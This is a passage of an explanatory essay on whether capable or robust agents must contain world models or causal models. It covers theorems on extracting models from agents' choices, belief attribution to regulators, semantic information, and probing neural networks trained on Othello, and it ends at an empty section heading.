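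If the failure rate is below one half, the robot must favour the better alternative whenever the difference is large enough. With a failure rate of 0.1, for example, it must favour any alternative with more than about a 56% chance of success. The observer now looks for the k at which ringing becomes more likely than flashing. For 50 pushes and P = 0.3, the guaranteed error rises from 0.07 to 0.11, because a robot that chooses at random can hide some of its ignorance.

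Cifuentes also proved the same result for agents that can't fully observe their environment, including agents that can't observe it at all. A robot with no sensors could ring its bell and then wander at random, trying every action. With unlimited time, it is certain to push the sticky door 50 times, and the door opens as often for this robot as for any other. The robot could reach its goal without ever finding out. It needs to know something about the door only when it chooses between the bell and the light.

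Cifuentes points out that the result depends on the theorem defining goals in terms of the real state of the environment, not what the agent observes. If goals referred only to observations, and every state looked the same, an agent could perform perfectly without any information about the dynamics. The result might also fail if agents had to reach their goals quickly, because moving at random would no longer be good enough.

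Cifuentes's third extension simplifies the goals. Formally, the goal "at most 15 openings in 50 pushes" is a list of every acceptable order of openings and failures, drawn from 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible orders. Cifuentes instead lets the agent choose between only two sequences, such as the door opening r times in a row and the door staying shut s times in a row.

If P = 0.3, for example, the door has a 0.3 probability of opening on a single push, 0.343 of staying shut for three pushes in a row, and 0.240 of staying shut for four. A perfect robot therefore bets on the door staying shut for three pushes rather than opening on one, but on it opening on one rather than staying shut for four. An observer who sees both choices can solve P = (1 − P)³ and P = (1 − P)⁴ to find that P is between 0.276 and 0.318. If she knows only that the robot's failure rate is at most 0.1, the range widens to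 about 0.26 to 0.33. These goals have a depth of at most 9, yet they give a much better estimate than five pushes did in the original procedure.

In general, the error in this version shrinks in proportion to (log N)/N, and the number of goals the observer needs grows only in proportion to N.

### Are the goals just exam questions?

Harwood and colleagues object that this class of goals "feels unnatural" and that success at these goals is equivalent to modelling the transition probabilities. For example, one goal might be to open a door at most 15 times out of 50, which nobody needs a robot to do. An agent that succeeds at such goals has correctly answered a series of questions about how often the door opens, so it isn't surprising that the frequency can be worked out from its answers.

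Cifuentes's result about robots without sensors strengthens the objection. If wandering at random is as good as any plan after the first action, these goals don't test whether an agent can find its way around, react to surprises or plan a route. Cifuentes says the goals have nothing to do with the environment apart from the one transition probability. The agent only needs that probability and enough arithmetic to tell which alternative is more likely.

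Richens and colleagues reply that the proof doesn't need an agent that can achieve every goal. About n fairly simple goals are enough to estimate each probability, and they think many other sets of goals would probably work too. They also argue that animals may face similar problems in nature. An animal choosing between two risky routes can't try both first, because it may die if it chooses badly.

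This answers the worry that the theorem applies only to impossibly capable agents well, but it also makes the theorem less relevant to general ability. If a robot's answers to a few questions about the door are enough to recover P, we could recover P just as well from a robot that can do nothing but answer those questions.

Probabilities are also much harder to recover from ordinary choices. Suppose the robot has one chance to deliver a parcel, either by pushing the sticky door once or by taking a lift that works 80% of the time. If a perfect robot takes the lift, the observer learns only that the door opens on at most 80% of pushes. With the door goals, she can find P accurately because she can adjust k until the two alternatives are almost equally likely. Everyday tasks may include enough close decisions, but the theorem doesn't show that they do. In Batra's example, even perfect choices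 for every reward over states weren't enough.

The theorem is also hard to use as a test in practice. The failure rate compares an agent with the best possible one, so to check it, an observer must know how well the best possible agent would do. For the door goals, this requires knowing P. She could find P by watching the robot push the door many times and counting how often it opens, but then she wouldn't need the theorem.

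I think the objection is right about what the proof tests, but it doesn't make the theorem trivial. The theorem and its extensions show that an agent can't do well at this class of long goals with only a rough idea of the probabilities, or just by choosing at random or reacting to what it sees, which might not have been obvious. They also show how accurate the information has to be.

### A model that the agent may never consult

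Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. Model-free methods train a policy directly, without building a model that predicts the results of actions. The theorem doesn't rule out producing a general agent this way, but that agent's policy must contain an implicit world model, so its training must have supplied all the information in that model. Training a general agent is therefore at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment. If such a model can't be learned, no one can guarantee that an agent will succeed at long goals it hasn't met before.

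But Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a world model. It doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. Suppose an engineer who has measured the sticky door writes a table with 51 rows, one for each k from 0 to 50, that tells the robot whether to ring or flash. The robot looks up the row and follows it. An observer could recover P = 0.30 from the robot's choices, but the robot, like Maria with her card, would not be using a model.

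A table covering every goal would be enormous. Even for the walker's coat, with two states and two actions, there are more than 10¹²⁰⁰ ways to write down a goal with three sub-goals. A size limit like Altair's would rule out such a table, and might support a stronger conclusion about the agent's internal structure. But the theorem doesn't use such a limit, and its proof relies on so few goals that a table could easily cover them.

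The conference that published the paper lists it under a slightly different title, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025). "Contain" describes the result better than "need", which could suggest that agents have to consult a model to succeed.

The procedure can also miss a model that an agent uses. Richens and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned how its environment works but makes mistakes when it plans. A robot might have an accurate record of how often the door opens and still get the arithmetic for 50 pushes wrong. Its first actions would then suggest that it knew little about the door, although examining its memory would reveal the correct figure.

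## What does success in changed environments add?

The theorem on general agents assumes that the dynamics never change. A related theorem covers agents that keep the same goal while the environment changes. It supports the stronger conclusion that such an agent's policy must contain information about what causes what.

An agent can often succeed in a single fixed environment by relying on correlations. Suppose everyone in a small town catches a stomach illness each winter, bacterial in some people and viral in others. A program chooses one drug for each patient, either an antibiotic, which cures only the bacterial form, or an antiviral, which cures only the viral form. A fifth of the town drinks from a well, and 80% of them get the bacterial form. The rest drink mains water, and 30% of them get the bacterial form. The program uses only each patient's water source, giving antibiotics to well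 drinkers and antivirals to the others. This cures 72% of the town, the most possible with that information alone.

The well may be contaminated, or the water may be harmless and the well drinkers may all be farmers who catch the bacteria from their animals. The program's record from ordinary winters would be the same in both cases, however many winters it covered. But suppose the water main bursts one year and everyone has to use the well, so the program prescribes antibiotics for the whole town. If the well is contaminated, the program cures 80% of patients. If the animals are to blame, only 40% of patients have the bacterial form, so the program cures 40% when antivirals would have cured 60%.

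### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects, and the arrows never form a loop. The graph comes with the probabilities of each variable's values, given that variable's direct causes. If the well is contaminated, an arrow runs from the source of a person's water to the form of the illness. If the illness comes from the animals, one arrow runs from farming to the water source and another from farming to the illness, but no arrow connects the water source and the illness.

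An intervention sets a variable from outside, replacing whatever normally determines it and leaving the rest of the graph unchanged. The burst main is an intervention that sets everyone's water source to the well, written do(well). P(bacterial | well) is 0.8 under both explanations, but P(bacterial | do(well)) is 0.8 if the well is contaminated and 0.4 if it isn't. Levine gives the example of smoke, which is normally evidence of fire but may not be if someone has switched on a smoke machine.

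### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent that does well enough under a large enough set of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. They measure performance by regret, the amount by which an agent's average score falls short of the best possible score. The agent knows which intervention is in force but can't practise under it, which excludes a program that tries both drugs for a week and keeps the better one.

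The interventions can fix a variable at one value or change its value by a rule, such as swapping "well" and "mains". They can affect several variables at once and can also hide information from the agent. The observer can mix two interventions by applying one with probability q and the other with probability 1 − q.

If the agent's regret is zero under all of these, its policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects its score, directly or indirectly. If its regret is at most δ, its policies determine an approximate model, whose error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

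The theorem has two other main assumptions. The agent's decision must not change the variables that its score depends on, so the choice of drug can't affect which form of the illness a person has. The best decision must also depend on the environment. If one drug cured both forms, the program could always prescribe it, and its choices wouldn't show whether it models the environment. The theorem also has rare exceptions, such as an environment where a variable changes how widely the scores vary without changing their average.

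Richens and Everitt point out that this limits what training can achieve. If a program is trained only on ordinary winters, its data don't distinguish a contaminated well from infected animals. No learning method can then guarantee low regret after a burst main unless it starts with further assumptions about causes or gets some data from changed environments.

### Finding the point where the agent switches

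Levine explains how to extract the model using an agent that chooses between two treatments, where a hidden variable determines which one works. An observer sets this variable to 1 with probability α and varies α until the agent changes its choice. At that point the two treatments must be equally good, which gives the observer an equation she can solve for an unknown quantity.

The same method works in the town. Suppose the well really is contaminated and the program has zero regret. To keep things simple, it can't ask patients anything and has to choose one drug for everyone. The observer wants to know how common the bacterial form would be if everyone drank from the well. Call this probability p. She tells the program that the whole town will use the well with probability q, and that otherwise a vaccine will rule out the bacterial form, so that everyone gets the viral one. A patient then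 has the bacterial form with probability qp, and antibiotics are the better choice if this is more than ½. The program switches from antivirals to antibiotics at q = 0.625, so

p = 1 / (2 × 0.625) = 0.8.

She repeats this with everyone on mains water. The program would prescribe antivirals in this case, so she mixes in a case where everyone has the bacterial form. The program switches at q ≈ 0.714, which gives p = 1 − 1/(2q) = 0.3. Since changing the water changes how common the bacterial form is, there must be an arrow from water to illness. If animals were the cause, both estimates would be 0.4.

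Finally, she leaves the water supply as it normally is and finds that p is 0.4. If a share w of the town drinks from the well, then 0.8w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.4, so w = 0.2. She has worked out what share of the town uses the well from a program that only chose between two drugs. Richens and Everitt found it surprising that an agent's choices, which depend only on average scores, are also enough to identify the relations between hidden causes.

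An imperfect program may switch too early or too late. If its regret can be as high as 0.1, it may cure up to 10 percentage points fewer patients than the best choice would. The observer's estimate could then be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.89 for the well and from 0.22 to 0.36 for the mains. These ranges don't overlap, so she can still tell that the water matters. But if the true figures were 0.8 and 0.7, she might get the same estimate for both and miss the arrow. Richens and Everitt measured how the procedure's accuracy depends on regret by testing it on simulated agents in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables.

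The observer also has to know what the agent is trying to achieve. A program that switches at q = 0.625 might have p = 0.8 in its model and value all cures equally, or it might have p = 0.64 and value curing a bacterial case 1.5 times as much as curing a viral one. Levine notes that without further assumptions, nobody can recover both the goal and the model from behaviour alone.

Like the theorem on general agents, this one doesn't show that the agent consults the model its policy contains.

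### New goals and new environments

In their paper on general agents, Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. They consider a state made up of two variables that change at the same time, one of which affects the other. An agent that knows the transition probabilities can plan perfectly for any goal in the class they study. But almost any set of transition probabilities is compatible with either variable being the cause.

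For example, suppose a robot presses a button that can open an inner door and an outer door. Both open on 40% of presses, neither opens on 40%, only the inner door opens on 10%, and only the outer door opens on 10%. The inner door's movement may usually trigger the outer door, or the outer door's movement may usually trigger the inner one. The percentages are the same either way, so the best plan for any goal is the same too.

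Now someone wedges the inner door shut. The outer door opens on only 20% of presses if the inner door triggers it, but still opens on 50% if the outer door triggers the inner one. Suppose the robot has one chance to get outside, either by pressing the button or by taking a lift that works 35% of the time. To choose well, it needs to know which door triggers the other. It didn't need to know this for any goal while both doors worked normally.

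This example shows that success at new goals isn't enough for success in new environments. The other half of the claim is that success in new environments provides everything needed for new goals. It rests on the 2024 theorem, which applies only to variables that affect the agent's original score. A program can prescribe the right drug whatever happens to the water supply without containing any information about the town's buses, so it may be useless for a goal that involves catching one. The theorem also excludes decisions that change the environment, and goals like the robot's depend on such decisions. "Strictly more" is therefore a fair description when the goals concern the same variables, but these two theorems alone don't establish it for every kind of agent.

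### What behaviour in one environment leaves open

An observer may be unable to predict what an agent will do in a new environment, even if she assumes that it has a world model and acts on it perfectly. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculated how much she can predict. They assume that the agent chooses whatever its model predicts will score best, and that the model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the original environment. They also assume that the observer knows those effects.

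In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure is at one of two levels, 0 or 1. It is at level 1 in two patients out of five. The hospital then wants to use the system for patients who take another drug that keeps their blood pressure at level 1. Bellot and colleagues describe two models that agree perfectly about the original patients but disagree about the new ones:

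| Treatment | Success in original patients | New patients, first model | New patients, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

A system with the first model would choose B for the new patients, and a system with the second would choose A. Both models make the same predictions for patients whose blood pressure was already at level 1, because the drug changes nothing for them. Their predictions differ on what would happen to the other three fifths if their blood pressure were at level 1, which nobody has observed.

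The same reasoning gives a bound. Under any model that fits the observations, B's success rate in the new patients minus A's is at least

P_B(level 1 and success) + P_A(level 1 and failure) − 1,

where P_B and P_A are probabilities in the original patients under each treatment. In the worst case for B, it fails in everyone whose blood pressure was at level 0, and A succeeds in all of them. Here the bound is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. The corresponding bound for A's advantage over B is −0.8. Both are negative, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

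She could rule out A if level 1 were more common among the original patients. Suppose that among patients already at level 1, B always works and A works half the time, as in the example. The bound becomes positive once more than two thirds of the original patients are at level 1. With 90% at level 1, it is 0.35, and any system that meets the assumptions must choose B. Bellot and colleagues also show that observations from several environments can tighten the bounds. Such bounds could be useful for safety, because an observer may only need to rule out a dangerous decision, not predict exactly what the system will choose.

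But if the system learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not what, the observer can't rule out any decision, however much of its past behaviour she has seen. Looser assumptions about the system also weaken the bounds. If the system's model may be slightly wrong about the original patients, the two bounds in one calculation fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. If the observer knows nothing about how the system's goal relates to the measured score, there is no useful bound.

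### How much robustness can anyone demonstrate?

Few systems could be shown to meet the conditions of the causal theorem. The internal model principle requires a controller to tolerate only small changes in the plant, but the causal theorem requires an agent to cope with arbitrary settings of every variable that affects its score, including variables it can't observe. An intervention on a two-valued variable can leave it alone, fix it at either value or swap the values. Ten such variables allow 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations of interventions, not counting mixtures of them. Regret, like the failure rate, is also hard for an observer to measure without the model she is trying to find.

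An observer can still learn from a few well-chosen changes. If the program prescribes antibiotics after the water main bursts, and she knows this was the best choice, she can conclude that more than half the town has the bacterial form. That rules out the explanation involving animals. However, the program may have kept its old rule of giving antibiotics to well drinkers, which happens to be right in this case. Exposing that rule would take other changes, such as a vaccine against the bacterial form. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to a smaller set of changes would reveal part of the causal model, but they didn't prove how much.

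For most purposes, an agent may need only part of the model. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that it is unrealistic to expect a general agent to know how everything in its environment works, and that agents often succeed with a completely wrong model of whatever doesn't affect their task. Many web tasks, for instance, depend on one critical step such as logging in. The paper therefore tries to certify that an agent has the pieces of a model that a given set of goals requires.

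According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do change the environment. Their agent, like the original one, has information that identifies its environment, but real systems often have to infer this. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a planner that does so using an explicit causal model supplied by its designers, keeping probabilities for both the state and the change that has taken place.

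Extraction also assumes that the observer can question the agent without limit and learn its exact policy each time. If she sees only one action per question, and the agent chooses partly at random, she needs many repetitions to locate each switch. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments she would need to recover the causal graph and its probabilities to a given accuracy.

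## Is the model in the system or in the observer's description of it?

If an agent achieves enough goals or copes with enough changes, an observer can calculate a model of the environment from its policy. Most systems do far less, but Virgo and colleagues proved that an observer can consistently describe any system that performs a regulation task, however simple, as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as new information arrives. This holds for every regulator because the observer can supply the model.

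### Giving a thermostat beliefs

In the theorem, the system and its environment are both deterministic. The system has a set of internal states. Its current state determines its action, and its current state and latest sensor reading determine its next state. The environment's state and the system's action determine the environment's next state and the sensor reading.

The observer chooses which combinations of system state and environment state count as good. The choice may concern the environment, such as a room's temperature, or the system itself, such as an animal's body temperature. The system is a good regulator if there is a *regulating set*, a non-empty collection of good combinations that the system and environment never leave once they are in it.

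Suppose a thermostat has two internal states, on and off. The room warms by 1 degree a minute when the thermostat is on and cools by 1 degree a minute when it is off. The reading is "cold" at 19 °C or below, "middle" at 20 °C and "warm" at 21 °C or above. A cold reading turns the thermostat on, a warm one turns it off, and a middle one changes nothing. If it starts on in a room at 19 °C, this happens:

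| Thermostat now | Room now | Room next | Reading | Thermostat next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 19 °C | 20 °C | Middle | On |
| On | 20 °C | 21 °C | Warm | Off |
| Off | 21 °C | 20 °C | Middle | Off |
| Off | 20 °C | 19 °C | Cold | On |

The thermostat and room go round these four combinations forever, so the four form a regulating set for the goal of keeping the room between 19 and 21 °C. Let R be this set. The observer attributes to the system, when it is in state x, the belief that the environment is in one of the states

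ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R},

which are the environment states that occur together with x in R. When the thermostat is on, it "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20 °C, and when it is off, that the room is at 20 or 21 °C.

These beliefs have to change as a careful reasoner's would. Someone who knows the room is at 19 or 20 °C and that the heater is on expects 20 or 21 °C next. If the reading is then "warm", she concludes the room is at 21 °C. The thermostat switches off, so the belief attributed to it is now "20 or 21 °C", which is less precise but still correct. Virgo and colleagues allow a system to forget information like this, but not to rule out anything the reasoner still thinks possible.

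This always works. Suppose the system is in state x and the environment is in any state y that the system "believes" possible. Then (x, y) is in R, and so is the next pair, (x′, y′), because the system and environment never leave R. So y′ is among the states the system "believes" possible when it is in x′. This is true for every such y, so the new belief includes everything the reasoner still thinks possible. Since every pair in R is good, the system always "believes" that its goal is being met. The argument also works in reverse, so a system regulates its environment exactly when an observer can attribute beliefs to it in this way.

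### Several beliefs for one machine

The beliefs depend on the observer's choices. Suppose another observer counts anything from 18 to 22 °C as good. The largest regulating set now has the thermostat on between 18 and 21 °C and off between 19 and 22 °C. The thermostat and the room haven't changed, but when the thermostat is on, it now "believes" that the temperature is somewhere from 18 to 21 °C.

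An observer can also attribute a false model. Suppose an electrician connects the thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater, and the first observer still describes it as having beliefs about a heated room. When the thermostat is on at 20 °C, it "expects" 21 °C, but the room cools to 19 °C and the reading is "cold", which those beliefs rule out. No reading ever contradicts the second observer's description, because a heated room that had been at 18 °C would now be at 19 °C and also give a cold reading. He can go on attributing the belief that the room is between 18 and 21 °C even as its temperature drops to freezing.

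Virgo and colleagues' simplest example is a doorstop. It has only one internal state, takes in no information and never changes its action. Suppose it holds a door open in both calm and gusty weather. The regulating set then contains "open and calm" and "open and gusty", and the doorstop always "believes" that the door is open. The model attributed to the doorstop may include very complicated weather, but none of it depends on anything in the doorstop. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and don't recommend taking it seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs about a crime change as she eliminates suspects.

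The theorem applies even to systems that succeed without any apparent model, because their beliefs can be trivial. But simple beliefs can also be nontrivial. The thermostat's beliefs are nontrivial because they depend on its state, though they differ by only a degree. Virgo and colleagues leave open how to measure a system's distance from the trivial case.

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* that a controller with an internal model in that principle's sense can also be described as having beliefs, but these beliefs never respond to what the controller observes. For example, the machine that levels a platform under a moving crate could be described as believing that the crate is there, then that it left one second ago, then two seconds ago, with the belief changing only as time passes.

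Virgo and colleagues conclude that an observer imposes a model on a system from outside. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, in which we explain something's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. The observer has to decide where the system ends and its environment begins, what the system is trying to do, and which regulating set explains how it does so. But they add that the patterns that make an interpretation possible really are in the system, so these choices aren't arbitrary.

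An earlier paper in the same line of work, *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021), includes a machine that an observer can describe as working out the bias of a coin. Suppose such a machine counts heads and tails. After h heads and t tails, one observer might say that it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(h + t + 2), because it started out treating every possible bias as equally likely. Another might say (h + 10)/(h + t + 20), because it started out fairly sure that the coin was fair. After three heads and a tail, these probabilities are 0.67 and 0.54. Both descriptions follow Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, at every toss. Nothing in the machine favours either description, although the counts are in the machine under both.

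An observer also can't use the theorem to learn how the environment works, because she must already know its dynamics to find a regulating set. With the theorem on general agents, by contrast, she can calculate those dynamics.

### Beliefs that fit a set of choices

Decision theorists have attributed beliefs to agents for much longer, using representation theorems. The best known, by the statistician Leonard Savage, applies to an agent whose ranking of all possible actions obeys certain rules of rationality. For example, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. Savage proved that such an agent behaves as if it assigned probabilities to the possible states of the world and values to the outcomes, and always chose the action with the highest expected value.

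Suppose a woman would rather win £10 if it rains tomorrow than £10 if a card from a shuffled pack is a heart, but would rather bet on the card being red than on rain. Her probability of rain is then between 25% and 50%, and further choices would narrow it down. Her choices would be just as consistent if she lived in a desert where it never rains. We can use Savage's theorem to work out which beliefs fit her choices, but not whether those beliefs are accurate.

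Richens and colleagues make this point with an agent that picks every action at random. We may be able to find a world model and a set of values under which this behaviour is optimal. For instance, if the agent values all outcomes equally, no action is better than any other, whatever the world is like. But someone could build this agent without learning anything about the world.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, proved a general result of this kind. They describe a system as having the goal of making some event happen at least once, and beliefs about its environment under which its behaviour is optimal. Every system has at least one such description, though it may be trivial. Some descriptions fit only one policy, but if memory is unlimited, only deterministic policies have descriptions like this. Any description that makes it optimal for the random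 agent to toss a coin between left and right must make the two equally good, so it also fits an agent that always goes left.

The attributed beliefs can also differ from what the evidence supports. Suppose a robot has to enter the room that contains a hidden beacon, but gets no signal when it succeeds. The beacon is in the kitchen with probability 70% and in the cellar with probability 30%. The robot does best to visit the kitchen and then the cellar. After it visits the kitchen, the evidence still gives the kitchen 70%, because the robot has observed nothing new. But it heads for the cellar as if it were certain that the beacon was there. In general, McGregor and colleagues show that the attributed beliefs can follow Bayes' rule on the assumption that the system hasn't succeeded yet, even if it has. (They also show how to redescribe the problem so that ordinary updating fits the same behaviour.)

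These results differ from the theorem on general agents in their assumptions. Savage assumes that an agent's choices are consistent with one another, while Richens and colleagues assume that the agent succeeds in the real environment. A random agent fails too often to meet their condition, so their theorem doesn't imply that it has a model.

### Does the system use the information it carries?

A system can carry information about its environment that makes no difference to it. A tree's rings record past droughts, but the tree doesn't need the record to survive. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) proposes a test for whether information matters to a system. An observer scrambles the correlation between the system and its environment, leaves everything else alone, and checks whether the system maintains itself as well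 as before.

They measure how well a system maintains itself by its *viability*, which they define as

V = −H(X_τ),

where H(X_τ) is the entropy of the system's own state after a chosen time τ. They chose entropy partly because staying alive requires a system to stay within a tiny fraction of its possible states. Only a minute share of the ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms produce a living bacterium, so if the entropy is high, the bacterium is probably dead. But low entropy doesn't guarantee survival, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge, any more than it guarantees that a commuter arrives dry. An alternative is to use the probability that the system stays in a set of viable states, if someone can specify that set.

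To scramble the information, we can imagine many copies of the system, each in its own environment, and shuffle which system is in which environment. The value of the information is the viability without shuffling minus the viability with it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert give three examples:

- If we swap rocks between fields, they will be just as intact a year later, so the information has almost no value to them.
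- A hurricane needs a warm ocean and a cool atmosphere, but it will do about as well over the next hour if we swap its surroundings for others of the same kind.
- Birds that have hidden food for the winter will be more likely to starve if we move them to other forests, because their memories no longer match the hiding places.

*Semantic information* is the part of the information that affects viability. We measure it by scrambling as much of the information as we can without changing viability, then counting the bits that remain.

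In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's worked example, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five locations, and food is equally likely to be in any of them. The agent has a record of where the food is and walks towards the recorded location. It can eat food up to one step away and dies if it goes too long without eating. The record carries log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of information.

If we scramble the record completely, the agent still eats straight away whenever the food is in one of the middle three locations. The food is at one end or the other 40% of the time, and in 60% of those cases the agent stays in the middle or walks the wrong way, so it starves 24% of the time overall.

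But the agent doesn't need the whole record. It can reach all three middle locations without moving, so we can scramble the differences between them harmlessly. The record then has to distinguish only "left end", "middle" and "right end", which have probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. This takes

2 × 0.2 × log₂ (1/0.2) + 0.6 × log₂ (1/0.6) ≈ 1.37 bits,

so 1.37 of the 2.32 bits are semantic information and the rest make no difference.

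Information can also have negative value. In a variant of the example, the agent uses the same record to walk away from the food, so scrambling the record helps the agent. Kolchinsky and Wolpert see this as an advantage of their definition, since meaningful information should also be able to mislead.

A similar test works for information that a system gathers as it goes. In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) simulated a forager that heads for food when it detects some nearby. They added noise to its sense of direction and ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels. The forager's life expectancy barely changed until the noise passed a threshold, then dropped sharply.

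A forager that detects food 5 metres away and can collect anything within 1 metre can head up to about 11.5 degrees off course and still pass close enough to collect the food. In Sowinski and colleagues' measure, limiting the error to that range takes about 4 bits of information per detection, and greater precision would be wasted.

### What scrambling misses

The scrambling test shows whether a system depends on information, not whether it has a model. Kolchinsky and Wolpert write that their framework "side-steps" the question of internal models. If we scrambled the order of the mornings that the three commuters see through their windows, Tom, Maria and Joan would all take the umbrella on the wrong days, although only Joan consults a model.

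The test can also miss information about the dynamics. Suppose all the birds in a northern country inherit a rule to fly south in autumn. If we shuffle them between northern forests, the rule works as well as before, so the test assigns it no semantic information. Now suppose we add birds from the southern hemisphere, which inherit a rule to fly north when their winter approaches. If half the birds come from each hemisphere, the inherited direction carries 1 bit of information about which way leads to warmth. When we shuffle the birds between hemispheres, about half of them fly towards the cold.

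The same rule in the same bird therefore carries 0 bits or 1, depending on which environments we compare. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that a scientist has to choose the environments, the timescale, the boundary of the system and the measure of viability. They suggest instead looking for the choices that give the most semantic information. This might reduce the observer's role, but she would still have to decide that semantic information was the right thing to maximise.

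### Who used the model, and when?

Natural selection put the migration rule into the birds. Some philosophers think that this history gives a trait its meaning, a view called teleosemantics. A frog, for example, snaps at small black spots because the spots its ancestors saw were usually flies. On this view, a black spot means "fly" to the frog, even if an experimenter is rolling lead pellets past it.

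Kolchinsky and Wolpert reject this approach for their purposes because it depends on a system's past and applies only to things that have undergone natural selection. Their definition would treat an evolved frog and an identical one built in a laboratory the same. That is reasonable for studying what information does for a frog now, but it leaves out how the frog came to have a rule that works.

The origin matters because someone may use a model to make a system that then runs without one. Suppose a gun fires shells at 100 metres per second. Ignoring air resistance, a shell fired at an angle θ lands at a distance of

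v² sin 2θ / g,

where v is its speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. An engineer uses this formula to write a table for the gun's crew, which tells them to raise the barrel to 14.7° for a target 500 metres away and to 25.9° for one 800 metres away. The engineer consulted a model of how shells fly, but the crew only look up the angle.

She could have made the same table without a model, by firing the gun at many angles and writing down where the shells landed. The information would then have come from trial and error, as it did for Maria's grandmother. Richens and colleagues call learning a general agent's policy "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model. But the gun table shows that this equivalence doesn't imply that anything consults a model during learning or afterwards.

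One answer is that the gun crew's table has an implicit model of how shells fly, because its entries are right only if shells fly in a certain way. This is enough because someone who found the table could calculate from a single entry that v²/g ≈ 1,020 metres, and then predict the range at any angle, including angles that aren't in the table.

But the person who makes this calculation has to supply the formula, so part of the model comes from her, not the table. This objection is weaker against Richens and colleagues' procedure, which needs no formula for the particular environment.

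The other answer is that the table has no model, because neither the table nor the crew works out what a shell would do. Suppose damp powder lowers the shell's speed to 80 metres per second, so that at 14.7° it lands 320 metres away instead of 500. The engineer can calculate from the new speed that the barrel should be at about 25°. The crew could adjust their aim after seeing where the first shell lands, but they couldn't get the right angle from the table beforehand, even if someone told them the new speed.

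Both answers are right about the table but differ on what "model" should mean. The first is enough if we want to know what information went into a policy or could be recovered from it. The second is more useful if we want to know how a system will perform with damp powder, because accurate shots in dry weather don't show whether anyone can recalculate the angles.

The answer also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If the engineer updates the table whenever the powder changes, the engineer and crew together have a used model, though the crew alone still don't. Similarly, if a training program uses a model to keep correcting a policy, the program and policy together have a used model, but the finished policy may run without one. To find out whether the policy itself uses a model, an observer has to look for one inside it and check whether altering that model changes the policy's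 behavior, as researchers have tried to do with trained neural networks.

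## What do the internals of trained networks show?

A trained neural network is much easier to inspect than a brain. Between receiving an input and producing an output, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can record these numbers, then run the network again with some of them changed.

They look for a used model in two steps. The first is probing, which tests whether the activations contain some feature of the world, such as whether a square on a board is empty. A researcher trains a small separate program, the probe, to predict the feature from the activations. The simplest kind is a linear probe. It gives each possible answer k a score

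w_k · g,

a weighted sum of the activations g, and picks the answer with the highest score. If its predictions are accurate, the activations carry the information, but the network may make no more use of it than a tree makes of its rings.

The second step, intervention, tests whether the network uses the information the probe finds. The researcher changes the activations so that the probe gives a different answer, then checks whether the network's behaviour changes to match. With a linear probe, she can add w_k to the activations. This raises the score for answer k by w_k · w_k, which is always positive.

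### A game board inside a network

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) is an influential early example of both steps. They trained a network on the board game Othello, in which each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, and trapped discs then change colour. The network received only lists of moves, written with 60 symbols, and no information about the board or the rules. Its task was to predict a legal next move, whether or not it was a good one.

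After training on 20 million random games, the network's top choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It hadn't just memorised games, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers left out every training game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than on an untrained network. But a slightly more complex, nonlinear probe was wrong on only 1.7% of squares at the best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong on about 26% on an untrained network, so the probe wasn't just working out the board from traces of the moves.

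To intervene, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe decoded a board with one disc changed. They had to repeat this at each later layer, because those layers also drew on activations from earlier moves, which still reflected the old board. The altered board has different legal moves, and the researchers found that they could control the network's predictions by changing the activations.

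A linear probe does work if it is trained to detect a different feature. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network represents each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, instead of black or white. The turn can be coded as +1 for black and −1 for white, and each disc as +1 if it belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Multiplying the two numbers gives the disc's colour, with +1 for black. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, which can't calculate this product, so it could fail to detect colour even if the network stored both numbers perfectly.

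### A planner that nobody designed

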